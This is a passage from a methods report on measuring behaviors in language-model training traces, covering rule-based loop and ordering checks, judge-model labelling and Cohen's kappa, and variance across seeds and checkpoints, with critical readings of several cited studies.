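Some of these definitions came from a pilot study. Yang, Liu and Sun first flagged any call the agent made twice in a row. In the three cases that occurred without reminders, the agent moved on by itself, so they raised the threshold to three calls. They also tried to find loops from tool names alone, but couldn't separate sensible iteration from unproductive repetition, because an agent that edits and tests the same file five times may be making progress each time.

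The percentages in the last column show that a precisely defined rule can still flag the wrong behaviour. Failure Inertia reliably finds repeated errors, but an agent may run a failing test twice on purpose to reproduce a bug. A rule meant to find stuck agents therefore has a sensitivity and a specificity, like any keyword list, and researchers need to check both at every checkpoint they compare. The table covers only false alarms and doesn't estimate how many stuck agents the rules missed.

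Counts of rule triggers can also be misleading. Longer rollouts give a rule more chances to trigger, so Yang, Liu and Sun report triggers per 100 steps. Even this rate can mislead when one episode triggers a rule repeatedly. The Strategic Fixation rule triggered 1,124 times in 144 rollouts under one form of assistance and 236 times in 140 rollouts under another. Most of the difference came from triggers on consecutive steps, and the number of affected rollouts was nearly the same.

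### Rules about order

Researchers who want to test many different sequences need a general way to write them down. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, adapt *linear temporal logic*, a notation for statements about the order of events. Its two most useful operators here are G, for "at every point in the trace", and F, for "at this point or later". One of their examples is

G(search → F cite),

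which means that every search must eventually be followed by a citation. A trace that searches, reads and cites satisfies the rule. One that searches, cites and searches again violates it, because no citation follows the second search.

A trace with ten searches and one citation at the end also satisfies the rule, because that citation comes after all ten. So does a trace with no searches. If a model stopped searching during training, its compliance would therefore rise to 100%. Researchers should report how many traces contained a search, and calculate compliance only among those.

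The language can also refer to particular items, as in a rule that every file the model reads must later be written back. That is stricter than requiring some file to be written after each read. Several rules can be combined into a score, which is 1 minus the violated rules' share of the total weight. If three rules have weights of 2, 1 and 1 and a trace violates only one of the lighter ones, it scores 0.75. Elkoussy and Perez also used this score as a training reward. Such training rewards the model for following the rules, so an increase in the sequences they require is not evidence of emergence.

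A rule that something must happen "eventually" can't fail until the rollout ends. A rollout cut off by a length limit may therefore break the rule only because the model reached the limit first. If later checkpoints hit the limit less often, compliance will rise even if the model's behaviour is otherwise unchanged.

Elkoussy and Perez give an example of what such rules add to a check of the final answer. Two runs of an agent give the same answer to a question about a code repository, but one searches the repository and reads the relevant file, while the other makes no retrieval calls. The rules separate the two by requiring a search before the answer, a call that reads a file, and a tool result containing every name or number in the answer. The last requirement makes the check depend partly on wording again, because a regular expression has to pick out the names and numbers. Elkoussy and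 Perez also compared this requirement with a judge model's verdicts.

A trace can satisfy all three rules even if the model didn't use the results of its tool calls. The model may have learned the answer in pretraining and made the calls because the prompt required them. The log would contain the same calls in the same order, and the right names would still appear in the results.

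## Labelling behaviours with language models

A rule applied to a tool log can show that a search came before an answer, but not that the model understood the search results. Checking that requires reading the trace, and a training run can produce millions of traces. Researchers therefore often use a *judge model*, a language model that receives a definition and a trace and returns a label. A judge can recognize a correction without the usual phrases, and can ignore the word "wait" when it refers to passengers waiting for a train. But its errors are harder to predict than those of a keyword list, because nobody can tell from the prompt exactly which traces it will mark.

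### Definitions, units and evidence

Researchers begin with a taxonomy, a list of behaviors with their definitions. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) defines four behaviors that later work often refers to. The table applies them to the invented trace from the start of this report, in which the model gets a total of 2,733, runs a program that prints 2418, and identifies its error, which was counting some numbers twice.

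| Behavior | Definition | In the invented trace? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verification | Systematic checking of intermediate results | Yes, the model checks its total with a program |
| Backtracking | Explicit revision of an approach after detecting an error | Arguable |
| Subgoal setting | Breaking a complex problem into manageable steps | Arguable |
| Backward chaining | Working backwards from the desired outcome | No |

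The backtracking label is arguable because the model keeps its approach and only subtracts the numbers it counted twice. Gandhi and colleagues also describe backtracking as "abandoning failing approaches", which would exclude this trace, and as text that contradicts and replaces earlier steps, which would include it. The subgoal-setting label is arguable because the model adds up two sets of multiples separately but never states a plan. Careful readers and judges could disagree about both labels, so a good prompt also includes exclusions and borderline examples.

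The researchers then choose whether the judge labels whole traces or individual calls. A judge labelling whole traces would mark the invented trace once for verification, while one labelling calls would assess each program separately and might mark the first as a check and the second as confirmation of a result the model already had. Labelling whole traces takes fewer judgments but, as with keyword lists, longer traces are more likely to be marked as showing a behavior.

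It also helps to make the judge quote the passage that supports each positive label. A short script can then confirm that the passage occurs in the trace and that the model, not a tool, wrote it. This check catches invented quotes, but not real passages that the judge misread.

To catch misreadings, people have to label a sample of traces without seeing the judge's labels. Two people should label each trace independently. If they often disagree, the definition is probably too vague, and a better judge won't solve the problem.

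### Four behaviors in a number game

Gandhi and colleagues wanted to know why two models of similar size responded differently to the same training. They trained the base models Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for 250 steps on Countdown, the arithmetic game described earlier. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

GPT-4o-mini labeled the four behaviors in the models' outputs. Verification and backtracking became more common in Qwen as its accuracy rose, while Llama showed little of either throughout training. Qwen had also shown all four behaviors more often than Llama before training, which supports the view that reinforcement learning amplified behaviors the model already had.

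To test whether the behaviors mattered, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that displayed them. Reinforcement learning then brought Llama to about Qwen's level. Fine-tuning on empty reasoning, or on placeholder text of the same length, left it at 30–35%. Solutions that displayed the behaviors but reached wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

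This is much stronger evidence than a pair of rising curves, because the researchers changed the behaviors and kept the later training the same. It shows that demonstrations of these behaviors were enough to help one small model learn one game. Gandhi and colleagues also call the behaviors necessary, but showing that would require ruling out other ways for Llama to improve.

Their results also show why verification is hard for any judge to label. Early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried combinations until it found the right one, without commenting on the failures. A judge that requires an explicit comparison would report less verification in the later traces, although the model may still have been checking every attempt against the target.

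Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained several families of base models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* and, using similar labels, found that longer responses did not always contain more verification.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of traces that two labelers label the same way. This share can be high even if one of them is guessing. If a behavior occurs in 5% of traces, a labeler that always answers "no" will agree with a perfect one 95% of the time.

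*Cohen's kappa* subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two labellers would agree if each kept its own overall rate of positive labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Elkoussy and Perez asked language models where to find functions and classes in code repositories, then used a rule and a language-model judge to check whether the tool results supported the answers. The rule called an answer "grounded" if every name and number in it appeared in some tool result. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the question, the tool trace and the answer, and decided whether the trace supported every factual claim. The two agreed on 77.6% of traces, but kappa was only 0.09, which means they agreed little more than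 expected by chance.

The judge labelled 6.4% of answers grounded, the rule labelled 20.9% grounded, and the two agreed on 77.6% of answers. By chance, both would label an answer grounded in 0.064 × 0.209, or 1.3%, of cases, and not grounded in 0.936 × 0.791, or 74.0%. Chance agreement is therefore about 75.4%, and kappa is (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or 0.09. If each had labelled half the answers grounded, the same agreement would have given a kappa of 0.55.

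Elkoussy and Perez attribute the low kappa to this imbalance, and conclude that the judge treats passing the rule as necessary but not sufficient for calling an answer grounded. If that were true, every answer the judge called grounded would also have passed the rule. The three published percentages are enough to reconstruct the counts and check whether this holds.

| Per 1,000 traces | Rule: grounded | Rule: not grounded |
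| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge: grounded | about 25 | about 39 |
| Judge: not grounded | about 184 | about 752 |

More than half of the answers that the judge called grounded had failed the rule. The imbalance explains why 77.6% is unimpressive, but the low kappa also reflects a real disagreement about which answers are grounded. Some of this disagreement may come from refusals, since an answer with no names or numbers passes the rule automatically, and Elkoussy and Perez say that many of the grounded traces were refusals. They could find out which labeler was right more often by having people read a few dozen traces from each of the two cells where the labelers disagree.

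Kappa doesn't show which labeler is right, and two judges can agree because they share a bias. Kappa also depends on how common the behavior is in the sample. It may be much higher on a sample with equal numbers of positive and negative cases than on ordinary traces, even if the judge makes errors at the same rate in both.

### What thinking models do more often

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used a judge on a much larger scale in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*. They asked whether the behaviors that training makes more common also accompany correct answers. They compared 15 open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, eight text-only and seven that also accept images. Of the 15, eight were "thinking" models, trained to reason at length before they answer, and seven were comparison models, mostly ordinary instruction-tuned versions from the same families. Each model answered about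 350 questions from each of three benchmarks, producing 15,282 traces in total.

GPT-4o labeled every trace for nine behaviors. Three concern doubt and revision: self-correction, hypothesis testing (considering alternatives) and uncertainty acknowledgment (expressing doubt or confusion). The others are planning, goal tracking, evidence citation, knowledge alignment (using the right facts or framework for the subject), self-awareness (recognizing what the given information can't settle) and confidence calibration (being as certain as the reasoning justifies).

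To check GPT-4o's labels, Nyandwi and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash label 600 of the same responses to MATH-500 problems. Averaged over all behaviors, each model agreed with GPT-4o 84–89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46–0.56. Agreement varied a lot by behavior. Kappa was 0.71–0.79 for uncertainty acknowledgment, which usually comes with phrases such as "I'm not sure", but only 0.51–0.59 for hypothesis testing. For self-correction, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, depending on the model compared with GPT-4o. Agreement on self-awareness was lower still.

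The researchers also checked 120 traces by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 95.1% of 720 decisions, a kappa of 0.90. They agreed with GPT-4o much more than other judges did, which is surprising. The difference may be partly because the manual check covered only six behaviors. The checkers may also have seen GPT-4o's labels, since the paper describes them as verifying traces, and people tend to accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves.

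The table gives the main results for text-only models. *Lift* is accuracy when the behavior is present minus accuracy when it is absent, in percentage points. The last column compares eight responses that one thinking model, Qwen3-4B, gave to the same problem, which removes the effect of problem difficulty.

| Behavior | Thinking models, MATH-500 | Comparison models, MATH-500 | Lift, all text benchmarks | Difference on the same problem |
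| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-correction | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 | +26.7 |
| Hypothesis testing | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 | +4.8 |
| Uncertainty acknowledgment | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 | +0.6 |
| Self-awareness | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 | +18.7 |
| Confidence calibration | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | +30.5 |
| Knowledge alignment | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 | +59.6 |
| Goal tracking | 80.4% | 81.7% | +52.5 | +40.5 |
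| Evidence citation | 86.1% | 91.2% | +49.1 | +29.9 |
| Planning | 91.2% | 92.3% | +26.3 | +12.0 |

Thinking models corrected themselves, tested hypotheses and expressed doubt far more often, and the same gap appeared on all six benchmarks. Longer traces explain only part of the gap. When Nyandwi and colleagues sorted the text-only responses into five groups by length, thinking models still showed the three behaviors more often in every group except the shortest.

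These three behaviors also had the lowest lift. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that no behavior is both strongly amplified and strongly predictive of success. This is convincing for uncertainty acknowledgment and hypothesis testing, which also made little difference on the same problem, but less convincing for self-correction. In the last column, self-correction does better than self-awareness and nearly as well as confidence calibration, two of the behaviors with the highest lift. Its overall lift is probably low because models correct themselves more on hard problems. Among traces with at least one detected failure, those with self-correction reached the right answer 39 percentage points more often.

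### A judge that knows the answer

The high lift of confidence calibration has a more serious problem, because GPT-4o received the correct answer with each trace. A model that reasons weakly and says it is unsure is well calibrated, even if its answer is wrong. Yet GPT-4o found confidence calibration in 84.7% of correct text-only traces but only 0.6% of incorrect ones. It found expressions of uncertainty in 30.8% of the incorrect traces, so it must have judged nearly all of those traces to be badly calibrated.

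Some of the traces with wrong answers may have been badly calibrated, because a model can hesitate over one step and then state a wrong answer with full confidence. But a rate of good calibration so close to zero suggests that the judge often treated a wrong answer as proof of bad calibration. The response format made this easier, because GPT-4o had to give 28 true-or-false labels at once and say whether the reasoning reached the correct conclusion before labeling any of the nine behaviors. GPT-4o was instructed to evaluate each label independently, but its verdict on correctness was already in the text it was continuing and could influence the later labels.

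If the label partly reflects whether the answer was right, it will predict correctness however confident the model was. Comparing responses to the same problem doesn't help, because a judge that has the correct answer can still separate right responses from wrong ones.

Nyandwi and colleagues defend the label in two ways. They point out that confidence calibration was rare in lucky guesses, where a model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, so the label can't simply mean "correct". This is a fair point, although the same judge decided which answers were lucky guesses. They also flipped up to 20% of the labels at random and found that the ranking of behaviors hardly changed. But random flips don't test the effect of errors that depend on whether the answer is correct, as this judge's do. A better test would be to label a few hundred traces again without showing the judge the correct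 answer and see how much the lift falls.

A third experiment avoids the problem because it measures accuracy directly. The researchers prompted Qwen3-4B to match its confidence to its reasoning, identify the right framework and notice missing information. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 84.8% to 90.6%. A prompt to express doubt at every step lowered accuracy to 80.2%. It is hard to tell which behavior caused the gain. Under the first prompt, confidence calibration rose by only 3.4 percentage points and self-awareness fell by the same amount. Expressions of uncertainty fell much more, from 55.0% to 33.8% of traces, so the model may mainly have benefited from hesitating less.

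The prevalence figures are more reliable. Whether a model wrote "I'm confused" doesn't depend on the right answer, and the other judges mostly agreed with GPT-4o about it. But the figures don't show that reinforcement learning caused the difference, because the released models had been through several kinds of training. Nyandwi and colleagues also labeled traces from two versions of OLMo-3 7B that had received supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The thinking version corrected itself in 34.5% of traces and the instruct version in 1.0%. In this family, at least, supervised fine-tuning alone produced a large gap.

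### Judging tool calls without hindsight

In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) designed a judge for tool calls that avoids some of these problems, as part of a study of why some models stop using tools during reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on demonstrations that used an image zoom and a Python interpreter, then trained it with GRPO and an outcome reward. A model that had seen one call per tool-using demonstration increased its call rate to about 75%, while one that had seen four or more almost stopped calling tools. The two models reached similar accuracy.

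They explain the difference with a simplified model of training, in which each possible rollout gains or loses probability depending only on its reward. If I is the call rate, C the accuracy of rollouts with calls and D the accuracy of rollouts without, then

rate of change of I = I × (1 − I) × (C − D).

This is a more exact form of the earlier argument from steady changes in the call rate.

Hu and colleagues suspected that the demonstrations with many calls gave too little reasoning before each one. They kept the 16% of these demonstrations that best preserved the original mix of tools while having the longest reasoning before each call, and repeated the training. After reinforcement learning, average accuracy over five benchmarks was 69.75%, compared with 66.24% for the model trained on the full set. Accuracy alone couldn't show what the filtered model was doing better, so they asked a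 judge, GPT-6.1-Sol, to label three decisions:

- whether the model had a reason to use a tool when it made its first call (one label per trace);
- whether each call used a suitable tool with suitable arguments (one label per call);
- whether the model correctly interpreted and used each result that the interpreter returned (one label per successful program).

For the first two decisions, the judge received the history up to the call, but not the call's result, the later turns, the correct answer or the name of the checkpoint. Withholding the result prevents hindsight from influencing the judge. In the invented trace, the first program printed 2418, which exposed a mistake and made the call look wise. If it had printed 2733, the same call might have looked like a waste, although the model would have had the same information when it made the call.

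Showing the judge the later turns would reveal the result indirectly, because the model writes there that the two totals don't match. It would also reveal how well the trace ended, and a judge may score the early steps higher when a trace ends well. Withholding the correct answer prevents the confidence calibration problem described above and stops the judge from approving a check just because the model's total is wrong. Hiding the checkpoint keeps the judge from favoring the model that the researchers expect to do better, although the style of a trace may still hint at which checkpoint produced it.

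The table shows the share of decisions that the judge approved. In each cell, the first figure is for the model trained on the full set, and the second is for the model trained on the filtered set.

| Benchmark and stage | First call justified | Suitable tool and arguments | Interpreter result used correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVista, before reinforcement learning | 31.2% / 34.4% | 33.3% / 34.9% | 7.7% / 16.0% |
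| MathVista, after | 62.5% / 46.9% | 21.5% / 35.5% | 41.9% / 71.3% |
| WeMath, before | 28.1% / 46.9% | 37.6% / 42.9% | 64.3% / 72.4% |
| WeMath, after | 18.2% / 43.8% | 57.1% / 65.6% | 58.5% / 84.2% |

The filtered model's clearest advantage was in using tool results. It also chose tools and arguments better in all four comparisons. For first tool calls, the judge preferred the full-set model on MathVista after reinforcement learning but the filtered model on WeMath.

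That reversal may be due to chance. Hu and colleagues don't report how many traces they sampled, but seven of the eight percentages for first calls match a sample of 32. For example, 62.5% is 20 out of 32 and 46.9% is 15 out of 32. If the samples were this small, the gap on MathVista is a difference of five traces. The remaining figure, 18.2%, fits a smaller sample, such as 2 out of 11, perhaps because the full-set model seldom used tools on WeMath after training.

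After reinforcement learning, the filtered model also used results correctly much more often, with a rise from 16.0% to 71.3% on MathVista. This may not mean that training made the behavior more common, because the model's call rate fell over the same period from more than half of rollouts to about 5%. The later sample therefore came from the few questions on which the model still chose to call a tool, and the results for those questions may have been easy to use. Labeling calls only on questions that both checkpoints chose to answer with code would make the comparison fairer, though it might leave very few traces.

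The strongest finding also depends on the label with the least blinding. To decide whether the model used a result correctly, the judge has to read the result and what came next, often including the final answer. Hu and colleagues report no comparison with human labels or a second judge for any of the three decisions. They acknowledge that the labels also leave out questions where the model should have called a tool but didn't.

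Even with perfect blinding, the judge's labels would still depend on its definition of a justified call. Under the definition in *PRIOR*, a judge could well approve the first call in the invented trace, because the model hadn't checked its total. The judge in *Spurious Tool Use* would have rejected it, because its instructions counted double-checking as unnecessary.

### Prompts that expect to find something

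Some prompts bias the judge toward a finding. A prompt to list the "beneficial reasoning behaviors" in a trace implies that there are some. It also gives the judge no way to report a harmful behavior, such as a check that led the model to abandon a correct answer. Researchers therefore can't use counts of these labels over training as evidence that the behaviors help. A neutral question, such as "Does the model compare this result with an earlier one?", doesn't imply that the behavior is good or bad. Researchers can also test a prompt on traces from which they have removed the behavior. If the judge still reports it in a tenth of these, it may also wrongly report it in about a tenth of ordinary traces that lack it.

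Fluent text may also bias the labels. Reinforcement learning can change how a model writes, and a judge may give more credit to a trace that includes "I will now verify this result" than to one in which the model runs the same program without comment. Researchers can measure this by having another model rewrite the prose around a fixed set of tool calls, once plainly and once with many such announcements. Because the calls and results are identical, any difference in the labels for tool use comes from the wording.

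Length can have a similar effect, which matters for *PRIOR* because the filtered model had learned from longer explanations. But by the end of training, the two models wrote about the same amount before their first call (385 tokens for the full-set model and 377 for the filtered one). Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain the judge's labels for first calls, but the filtered model still wrote more before its second and third calls.

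### Changes to the judge and the labels

Changing the judge between checkpoints can create an apparent trend. In the comparison by Nyandwi and colleagues, kappa for self-correction varied between 0.53 and 0.82 depending on which model GPT-4o was compared with, so judges differ in what they count as self-correction. If one judge marks self-correction in 20% of a set of traces and its successor marks it in 28% of the same set, a team that labels early checkpoints with the first and late checkpoints with the second would report a rise of 8 percentage points even if the behaviour had not changed. Companies sometimes update a hosted model without changing its name, so a team can switch judges without knowing it. The safest approach is to label all the checkpoints together in random order at the end of the project. If that costs too much, the team can relabel the same few hundred traces at intervals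 and check whether the labels change. The correction for sensitivity and specificity described earlier also works for judges, as long as the team measures both at every checkpoint.

Changes to the taxonomy are harder to notice. Researchers tend to read the most capable checkpoint most closely, find an interesting behavior there, such as checking one program with another, and add a label for it. If they apply the label only from then on, the behavior will seem to have appeared when they started looking for it. Relabeling the early checkpoints fixes this, but the taxonomy still favors late behaviors because nobody looked for habits the model had lost. For example, VisualThinker stopped producing HTML code early in training, and a team that wrote its labels from late traces would have had no label for this habit.

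A fairer method is to write the taxonomy from a mix of early and late traces without knowing which checkpoint each came from, fix the definitions, and then count the behaviors in traces nobody has read yet. Researchers who find a new behavior later can still report it, but they should say when they added the label and count the behavior in a fresh sample from every checkpoint.

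## Seeds, checkpoints and the shape of a curve

Suppose a perfect detector finds cross-checks in 30% of a model's rollouts at step 100 and in 36% at step 200. The rise could still be due to chance in the choice of test questions, the answers the model sampled, or the training run. Collecting more rollouts reduces only some of this variation.

### Four sources of variation

A test set is a sample of the questions researchers could have asked, and a different set would give a somewhat different rate. The model's answers are also a sample, because it may check its work in one attempt at a question and not in the next. A judge model adds noise if it labels the same trace differently on two occasions. Its consistent errors are a separate problem, since they don't average out. Training is also random. A *seed* is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the training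 problems, and two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models.

With R training runs, Q questions and K answers per question from each run, the variance of the average rate is roughly

run variance / R + question variance / Q + answer variance / (R × Q × K).

Suppose a behavior occurs in 30% of rollouts, with a standard deviation of 4 points between training runs, 30 points between questions and 35 points between answers to the same question. Random judge errors act like extra variance between answers. One run with 100 questions and 16 answers to each gives a standard error of 5.1 points. Sampling ten times as many answers, for 16,000 rollouts, lowers it only to 5.0. Spreading the same 1,600 rollouts over four training runs lowers it to 3.7.

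Thousands of rollouts from one training run are enough for a precise claim about the resulting model, such as "this checkpoint checks its answers in 30% of rollouts". But a claim that the training method produces checking is about all the runs the method could have produced, and the rollouts come from only one of those runs. Testing two models on the same questions removes much of the variance caused by differences between questions, but none of the variance between training runs.

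### Repeated answers from one model

ToRL's larger model scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, answering 13 of the 30 questions correctly. If the questions are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.433 × 0.567 / 30), or 9.0 points, and the true rate could plausibly be between 27% and 61%.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured the part of this error that comes from sampling answers by running the same models on the same questions with different sampling seeds. They describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, although most of the AIME 2024 values in their main results table are between 3 and 9. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points.

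The formula for 30 random questions would give a standard error of 8.3 points for that model. The measured figure, 4.8 points, is smaller because every run used the same questions, and a model solves some of them almost every time and others almost never. Answer sampling accounts for about a third of the total variance here, and the choice of questions accounts for the rest. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds on small tests. Ten seeds would cut the 4.8 points to 1.5, but the standard error including question variance would still be almost 7 points.

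This noise can account for some published gains. The developers of Open-RS, a set of models trained from this one by reinforcement learning, reported gains of 10–15% on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement, and one Open-RS model averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024. Moving an Open-RS model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8%. In *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, Verma (2026) mentions a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when the sample grew to 500.

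Tool use can add noise, because a difference in an early call can change every later one. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) reports that single-turn scores on a tool-calling benchmark were largely stable across ten seeds, while multi-turn scores deviated by up to about 3%.

The word "seed" can mislead because it sometimes refers to repeated runs of the same trained model. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) uses "seed variance" for the spread between five passes by the same trained models, which was 1–3 points. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) also holds the checkpoints fixed, and reports accuracies of 85.1 ± 1.8% and 90.6 ± 0.6% over four seeds for two models that use image tools. Small spreads like these are good evidence about the models tested, but they don't show what a second training run would have produced.

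### Repeated training runs

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught a model to reason in Greek using supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The questions were fixed and the models always output the most probable token, so the spread came from training.

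Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling error of their 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and describe the training variance as roughly twice as large. That ratio is uncertain because the training standard deviation of 4.4 points is estimated from only three runs, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The extra runs still led them to withdraw five conclusions they had already written down. They calculate that, at a standard deviation of 4.4 points, detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40 runs per configuration.

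Some behaviors varied much more than others across the models. Typical trace length stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of responses that lacked the requested answer line was 10%, 41% and 3%. A behavior can therefore be much more or much less stable than accuracy, so researchers have to measure the spread of each behavior separately.

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, give an example of a behavioral effect that recurs when training is repeated. They trained models to write programs with reinforcement learning. Some runs rewarded any program that passed the tests with small inputs, while others rewarded only programs that passed every test. The table shows means and standard deviations over three seeds for a 32-billion-parameter model. It reports the two kinds of failure for hard problems only.

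| Outcome | Small inputs only | All tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Program exceeded the time or memory limit | 17.3 ± 1.3% | 8.7 ± 0.9% |
| Program gave a wrong answer or crashed | 37.5 ± 0.7% | 49.0 ± 3.3% |
| Overall solve rate | 61.7 ± 0.5% | 61.6 ± 0.2% |

The gap in programs that exceeded a limit is 8.6 points, more than six times the larger standard deviation. The gap in wrong answers and crashes is about three and a half times the larger standard deviation. Accuracy alone would not have shown either change. Zheng and colleagues found the same trade-off in models that could run Python while solving a problem, but they repeated only the runs without tools.

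Researchers still rarely repeat tool-use training runs, but *DAGent* (2026) reports three runs for each of six search agents trained by reinforcement learning. Its main method had standard deviations below 1.6 points and beat GRPO with every seed.

Hu and colleagues also used three seeds to repeat their comparison between demonstrations filtered for longer reasoning and the full set. The filtered set gave higher accuracy with every seed, averaging 69.6% compared with 67.5%. Its lead was 3.5 points in the main run but averaged 2.1 across all three, so the other two runs must have averaged about 1.4. The main run probably overstated the size of the effect.

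Their curve of the call rate, however, comes from one longer run of each version. In the filtered model, the call rate fell from 58.5% to 2.9% by step 16, then climbed unevenly to 19.1% by step 64. With the study's 6,431 test questions, sampling error would be well under a percentage point, so the rebound is real for that run, but a second run might not show it. If training had stopped at step 16, the collapse would have looked permanent.

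Repeating training with different seeds can show that only some of a method's gains are reproducible. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a modified GRPO with the original on AIME problems. With the seed used for the main experiment, the modified version gained 1.0 point in ordinary accuracy, but with the other two seeds it lost 0.1 and 0.5, so the gain looks like luck. Its lead in problems solved at least once in 256 attempts looks dependable, at 4.4 points in the main run and 3.4 and 2.3 in the others.

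### Resampling by question and by run

Researchers often estimate uncertainty with a *bootstrap*, which treats the data as a stand-in for the population they came from. To resample by question, a researcher draws 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and recalculates the rate using all the answers to each drawn question. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated rates gives an interval. If the researcher draws individual rollouts instead, 16 attempts at one question count as 16 independent pieces of evidence, and the interval is usually too narrow. To estimate uncertainty in a change between two checkpoints, the researcher should include the answers from both for each drawn question.

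To resample by run, the researcher draws whole training runs in the same way, each with all its checkpoints and rollouts. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) describes a simple version with ten seeds and three test episodes per seed. Episodes from the same seed are not independent, so the researchers averaged each seed's three episodes and then resampled the ten averages.

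Bootstrapping over runs works poorly with only three, because one resample in nine contains the same run three times and so shows no variation. Printing the three values is more honest. When two methods share seeds, the difference for each seed is also worth printing. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports per-seed gains over GRPO of 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Each method's scores had a standard deviation of about half a point, so the differences would probably have varied several times as much if the runs had been unrelated.

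Resampling by run also requires independent runs. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared 18 post-training runs from two base models but excluded runs with shared ancestry from its main estimates. For example, two of the models had learned from a third model's outputs and could have inherited its behavior. By the same reasoning, several checkpoints from one run, or several runs branching from one partly trained checkpoint, shouldn't count as separate runs.

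Duan's results also suggest caution about claims about particular questions. On problems the base model rarely solved, sampling noise explained only 5–7% of the variation in one run's gains. Independent runs shared another 28–36%, and most of the rest was specific to the run. The runs differed in training recipe as well as seed, so seeds alone would presumably account for less of the run-specific variation. If a model learns to check its work on geometry but not algebra in one run, another run could easily show a different pattern.

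### Choosing the best checkpoint

A training run may save dozens of checkpoints, and researchers often report the one with the highest score. That score is likely to be too high, because choosing the highest favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. If the checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly normal, the best score will on average be 1.16 standard errors above the true value with five checkpoints, 1.87 with 20, and 2.25 with 50.

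Choosing the best of many checkpoints can greatly overstate accuracy on a small test. Suppose 20 checkpoints all had the 28.7% true accuracy and 4.8-point sampling noise of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and each took the 30 AIME questions once. The best would be expected to score about 37.7%, 9 points above its true accuracy. That is slightly higher than the 37.0% average of DeepScaleR, the highest-scoring model Hochlehnert and colleagues tested among those trained from the DeepSeek model. Averaging ten attempts per question would reduce the expected excess to just under 3 points.

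The same bias affects measured rates of behaviors. A team that picks the checkpoint with the most cross-checks and reports the rate from the same traces will overstate how common cross-checks are. Neighboring checkpoints resemble each other, so some of a run's ups and downs are real, but the team needs fresh traces to tell which.

*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of checkpoint matters. In its experiments, AI agents selected fine-tuning data over five rounds, each of which produced a checkpoint. The results table gives scores for the last checkpoint, the one with the best average on a separate set of "proxy" tests, and the one that scored best in each subject on the reported test itself. When the agent Claude Code trained Qwen3-4B-Base, finance scores changed by −1.8, 0.0 and +1.7 points respectively, so the same experiment could support a claim of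 decline, no change or improvement.

The researchers call the third choice unusable in practice because it takes a different checkpoint for each subject. In 43 of 45 cases, the round chosen using the proxy tests was not the best one for the subject, and the difference averaged 2.0 points. They conclude that current agents struggle to improve every subject at once. Noise could also explain much of these differences. If all five rounds were equally good, the two choices would differ in about four cases out of five, and independent noise of 1.7 points per score would produce an average gap of 2.0 points.

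The usual remedy is to choose the checkpoint using one set of questions and report its results on another. A team can also decide before training to report the last checkpoint, or an average over the last few. Zheng and colleagues averaged the last four checkpoints when they compared solve rates.

### Smoothing and averaging

Curves from training logs are usually jagged, so researchers often plot a smoothed version. In *exponential smoothing*, each plotted value might be 90% of the previous plotted value plus 10% of the new measurement. If a model's call rate jumps from 10% to 50% in one step and stays there, the smoothed curve shows 14% at that step and only 36% nine steps later. Smoothing therefore makes a sudden change look gradual and seem to happen later than it did.

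Smoothing can also make noise look like a trend. With a moving average over 20 steps, two points five steps apart share 15 of their 20 measurements. They are nearly always close together, so the line looks steady even when the measurements jump around. A few unusually high measurements in a row produce a smooth hill, which a reader may mistake for a phase of training. Plotting the raw points faintly behind the line avoids most of these misreadings, as long as the researcher also states the smoothing method and window.

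Averaging over runs can also hide sudden changes. Suppose five runs each jump from 5% to 60% in a single step, at steps 40, 60, 80, 100 and 120. Their average rises by 11 points at each of those steps, and smoothing would turn this staircase into a gentle slope that matches none of the runs. This could easily happen if capabilities appear abruptly at points that depend on a model's random initialization, as in the work on sparse attention mentioned earlier. A plot should therefore show individual runs as well as the mean.

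### Jumps that come from the metric

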